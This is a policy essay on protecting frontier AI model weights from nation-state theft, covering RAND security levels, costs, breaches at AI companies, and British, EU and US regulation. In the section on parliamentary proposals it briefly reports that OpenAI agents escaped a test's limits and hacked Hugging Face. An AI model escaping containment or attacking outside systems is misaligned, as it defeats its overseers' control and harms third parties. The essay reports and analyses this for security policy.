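Training is harder to protect because it needs more computers and more people. Developers may want to spread a training run across several sites, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a top state attacker. If no one can, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives, and training across sites might become impossible. One speculative alternative is to synchronise the sites once a day.

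Research would slow down well before SL5. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights, so they already fail RAND's test at SL3. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights should wait at least 24 hours for review, and much popular machine-learning software would probably not pass a security check. Outside evaluators would lose access too, because RAND's SL4 rules never let third parties reach the weights. Evaluators could then run some of the deeper safety tests they want only through interfaces the company had built for them. RAND's experts gave widely different estimates of how much such measures would reduce productivity.

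The financial cost is also uncertain. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but this figure covers whole data centres, which would also do useful computing. He did not give the extra cost of security separately.

Companies would probably need government help too. RAND said in 2024 that implementing every SL5 measure would likely require help from the national security community, and Nevo thought a highly secure data centre unlikely without government support. Thiergart and colleagues list vetting among their open questions. A company vetting an applicant cannot search an intelligence agency's files for the person's contacts. Thiergart's team suggests that developers may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new laws. In Britain, NPSA and NCSC would be the obvious agencies to provide this help, and they could do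 much of it as advisers.

Some security experts doubt that SL5 is worth pursuing. A few of those RAND consulted claimed that no system could do much to hinder an OC5 operation. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. RAND itself puts an OC5 attacker's chance of reaching a network with no outside connection at 60 to 80%. Other experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. If either group is right, much of the money and research time a company spent on SL5 would be wasted.

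Supporters of SL5 can answer that RAND defines it as a system that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations, not all of them, and that a state can run only a few such operations. Stealing weights also differs from sabotage, because a thief has to get something like a terabyte out, whereas the attackers of Iran's nuclear programme had to get a small program in. A physical limit on outgoing data still works when an intruder is already inside. This is a good reply as long as the most capable models stay large, but RAND accepts that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

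Sceptics can also argue that a state does not need the weights if it can learn how to make them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques behind AI progress. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months because of better techniques. These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation. Protecting them against top states could mean restricting where researchers travel and whom they talk to, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding files does. But a thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make use of a technique, while stolen weights are ready to run. Protecting the weights is therefore most effective against states that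 cannot train a frontier model themselves, though states that can might prefer to steal the techniques.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports Nevo's view that even a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China. Thiergart and colleagues envision SL5 for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to a rival than any current product. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force expects that AI will probably reach that stage before SL5 is ready if it stays on its present path.

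Nevo and the task force respond to worries about the burden of SL5 by arguing that a company can build the facilities now and accept slower research only when a model warrants it. However, under the draft standard the developer itself sets the threshold at which a model needs SL5, so a company afraid of falling behind its rivals has a reason to set it high.

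## The case for binding security rules

People have complained almost from the start that British security advice on AI is not binding. When NCSC and its partners published their guidelines in November 2023, Chris Hughes, a security adviser at the software company Endor Labs, welcomed them as a source of good practice. But he said the largest challenge was getting anyone to follow them, because they were "all still largely voluntary", whereas European documents set requirements for companies. TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say* also reported his view that the guidelines offered little to organisations that already had decent security, which would include most frontier developers.

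Hughes was talking about AI suppliers in general. Critics who want binding rules specifically for frontier developers expect a company to spend too little on protecting its weights if left to decide for itself, even when its managers understand the threat and act sensibly.

### Why a company might spend too little

Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, perhaps because the thief used it to attack hospitals and power grids. Defences that cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points would be worth $200 million to the developer and $2.2 billion to society as a whole. If they cost $500 million, the developer would lose money by buying them. These numbers are invented, but defences are worth less to the developer than to society whenever outsiders bear part of the loss.

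Competition makes this worse, because a company that adopts strong security alone may fall behind. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may hold back on security if they believe their peers are doing the same. Every company might prefer that all of them be secure, yet still refuse to go first. A rule that binds them all removes this reason for waiting, at least among companies under the same government.

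Companies have their own reasons to invest in security. Their weights are valuable property, a theft would embarrass them, and the largest developers have plenty of money and expert staff. These are good reasons to expect a developer to keep out criminals, but weaker reasons to expect it to keep out an intelligence service, because each step up RAND's security scale costs more while the company's own loss from a theft stays about the same.

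### What happened in other industries

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the American government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025. They also compared compliance regimes, which are security rules backed by checks and by consequences for failing them. They count seven American regimes but list eight cases, covering nuclear power, chemical plants, electricity, health records, payment cards, cloud services for government, and two kinds of government contractor.

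The electricity industry tried voluntary rules first. After a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power, the industry set up a body called NERC to promote reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them. NERC itself asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

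Letting companies certify their own security also worked badly. The US Defense Department used to let contractors declare that they met its cyber security rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, and many contractors now have to pass an independent assessment. But a legal duty also needs enough inspectors to enforce it. American health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, and the office that enforces it once had only 60 investigators.

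This evidence is about whether organisations follow rules. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to say which regimes made organisations hardest to break into, and they spoke to few people then working at AI companies. A frontier developer also has far more money and expertise than a rural clinic or a small defence supplier, so it might follow advice more faithfully.

The study compares four ways to govern AI security:

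| Option | Whom it covers | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers who want to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers who choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
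| Self-regulation with government help | Developers who choose to cooperate | Low | Low | None |

The researchers base these ratings on their own judgement and do not recommend one option for every case. Officials who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe have reason to choose the first option, which has the best chance of securing weights against states. Those who think the risk is milder could accept a less secure option. Under the first option, Congress would create a regulator that sorted models into tiers by the computing power used in training. The regulator would inspect developers, attack their systems to test them, and penalise failures, if necessary by suspending a developer's operations.

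The third option has worked for payment cards, where an industry body sets security rules without legal backing. But a shop that breaks those rules risks losing the ability to take cards, and no AI industry body has comparable power over a developer.

### How well companies protect themselves now

Frontier developers would need little compulsion if they had already secured their model weights against states. Their published promises partly address the problem. Twenty companies have agreed since May 2024 to publish safety policies, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of weights. Eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, such as when its safeguards were not ready.

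*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its model weights from states, and doubts that it was on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, one level below RAND's highest. The nearest thing a voluntary policy has to a penalty is a promise to stop development, and Anthropic weakened its promise in 2026. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a grading of AI companies by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, urges Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". A company cannot weaken a law in this way when complying becomes expensive.

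Estimates put frontier AI companies' security at roughly SL3, a level not meant to stop states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after Anthropic's security lapses in the spring of 2026, put them at about that level. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Outsiders cannot check an anonymous account of private reviews, but it agrees with the earlier estimate. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that experts responded by calling for more government oversight and investment.

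Companies have taken security measures that no law required, and in places they have gone beyond SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, though it does not yet enforce the limit in hardware, as SL4 requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

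The shortfall is consistent with the underinvestment argument, but it could also have a simpler explanation, that the strongest defences take years to build. Secure hardware would still take time to develop under a new law, but the law could make companies start sooner.

### The breaches on record

The best-known breaches at AI companies involved much less capability than a state could use. No one has publicly shown that any of them involved a state or resulted in model weights leaving the company.

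In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. A state seeking research techniques would want the same messages. The incident shows that OpenAI could not then keep out an attacker less capable than a state, but it is weak evidence about the company's defences three years later.

Anthropic had three security lapses in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company meant to announce it. Anthropic then exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. These two lapses were careless errors that left information open to anyone who looked, so they are weak evidence of how the company would cope with a deliberate attack.

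The third lapse is more relevant to the threat from states. In April, on the day Anthropic began a restricted release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model is very different from copying its weights. But an intelligence service could also recruit or hack a contractor, and would probably try harder to stay unnoticed.

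In July 2026 Hacktron, a security start-up, took over two OpenAI employees' accounts. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that a state's hackers could easily steal the company's secrets. The break-in supports that conclusion for anything an ordinary employee can access, but it doesn't show whether hackers could easily steal model weights, which should have several more barriers around them. Still, Hacktron completed the first stage of an attack with a tiny fraction of a state's resources.

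A company can imitate a model without breaking in to steal its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were systematically imitating American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). A security rule that covered only the files containing the weights would not prevent this.

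### What the law requires outside Britain

The European Union comes closest to a general duty to prevent theft. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cyber security for the models and their physical infrastructure. The code of practice on general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply, explicitly covers theft of weights. METR notes that signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also state which attackers their defences are meant to withstand, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers they expect. A developer that expects a state to target it must therefore plan for state attackers, but the code does not require it to reach SL4.

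California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. This makes a company's own promises enforceable, but the company still decides how much to promise and could comply fully with a weak framework. The duty to report incidents covers stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The Illinois law will add a separate duty to protect weights.

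American defence procurement rules mostly protect the government's information. A contractor that holds sensitive defence information must follow the Defense Department's cyber security standards, but those standards would cover a developer's weights only if the weights counted as such information. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, directing the department to draw up requirements for securing the AI it buys against theft and other risks. However, a developer can avoid procurement rules by turning down defence work.

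### What Parliament and ministers propose

Britain has no comparable duty, and its current proposals mostly respond to dangers other than theft. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), covers containing AI systems and reporting incidents, but not theft. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for legislation against harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

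*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November, argues more broadly that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from their own. It identifies ten gaps in British regulation, including no duty to report incidents, no power to halt a model's deployment, and weak controls on models that companies use internally before release.

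Theft of weights is not among the ten gaps. The gap on internal use is the closest, because some barriers that keep an AI agent inside a company's systems would also stop a thief from taking weights out. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which Parliament could word to include harm done with a stolen model.

Ministers could amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, planned amendments on AI systems that escape human control and on the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office said more cautiously that the government would explore such changes. Neither account mentions the theft of model weights,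 though a reporting duty could cover it if ministers extended the bill to AI developers and defined an incident broadly enough.

Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Narayan also told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. This is sound advice for preventing misuse by customers, but it does not stop spies from stealing unreleased models.

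The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants to agree international principles first. On 30 November he gave MPs four: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said the independent experts might work inside the companies, where they could presumably examine security too. He called the principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which would continue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also wanted developers to keep powerful models in the hands of "good actors", which implies protecting the models from theft, but he proposed no security standard.

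### Objections to binding rules

Cost is the most common objection. Muncaster reported that Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks responded to Narayan's plans by warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Mitch and colleagues share some of this concern. American firms with fewer than 50 employees told officials and researchers that security rules for defence contractors were a serious barrier to entry, and some gave up defence work. A threshold could exempt most small AI companies.

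Binding rules would not help with the worry about China, whose developers may not face similar rules and could catch up while American developers wait for secure buildings and hardware. Harjas replies that a lead is worth little if China can steal it. This argument is persuasive for a model that China could not soon build itself. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a long delay could shrink the lead more than a theft would.

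Rules can also encourage box-ticking. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may complete the required steps and assume they are secure. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws received certificates. A regulator could guard against this by hiring skilled attackers to test each developer instead of relying on its paperwork. This would be quite feasible for a handful of frontier companies, though impossible for a million clinics, provided the government could recruit enough skilled people.

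Defenders of voluntary advice also fear that companies will hide their problems from a body that can punish them. The American regulators that Mitch and colleagues studied used penalties sparingly, and usually gave an organisation time to fix the problems they found. This may reassure a company that has acted in good faith and has a weakness to report, although it would probably still seek legal advice before reporting it.

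The worry that rules will become outdated quickly has a good precedent. American officials did not update the cyber security guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plant operators came to regard it as irrelevant. A law could require developers to withstand a particular class of attacker, without naming technologies, and leave a regulator to update the tests. Even the classes may need revision, because RAND defines them partly by the number of people in an operation, and AI is making small teams of hackers more capable.

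Britain's limited reach is a harder objection to answer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself points out that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British law could bind Google DeepMind's headquarters in London and the British offices of American developers, including their hiring and their staff's access to weights. For weights stored in American data centres, Britain could require good security of developers that sell to British customers. The European Union uses access to its market similarly, but Britain is a smaller market, and a developer might respond by keeping its best models out of the country. An international agreement would avoid that problem, but rules against Chinese spying would be awkward to negotiate in the G20 because China is a member.
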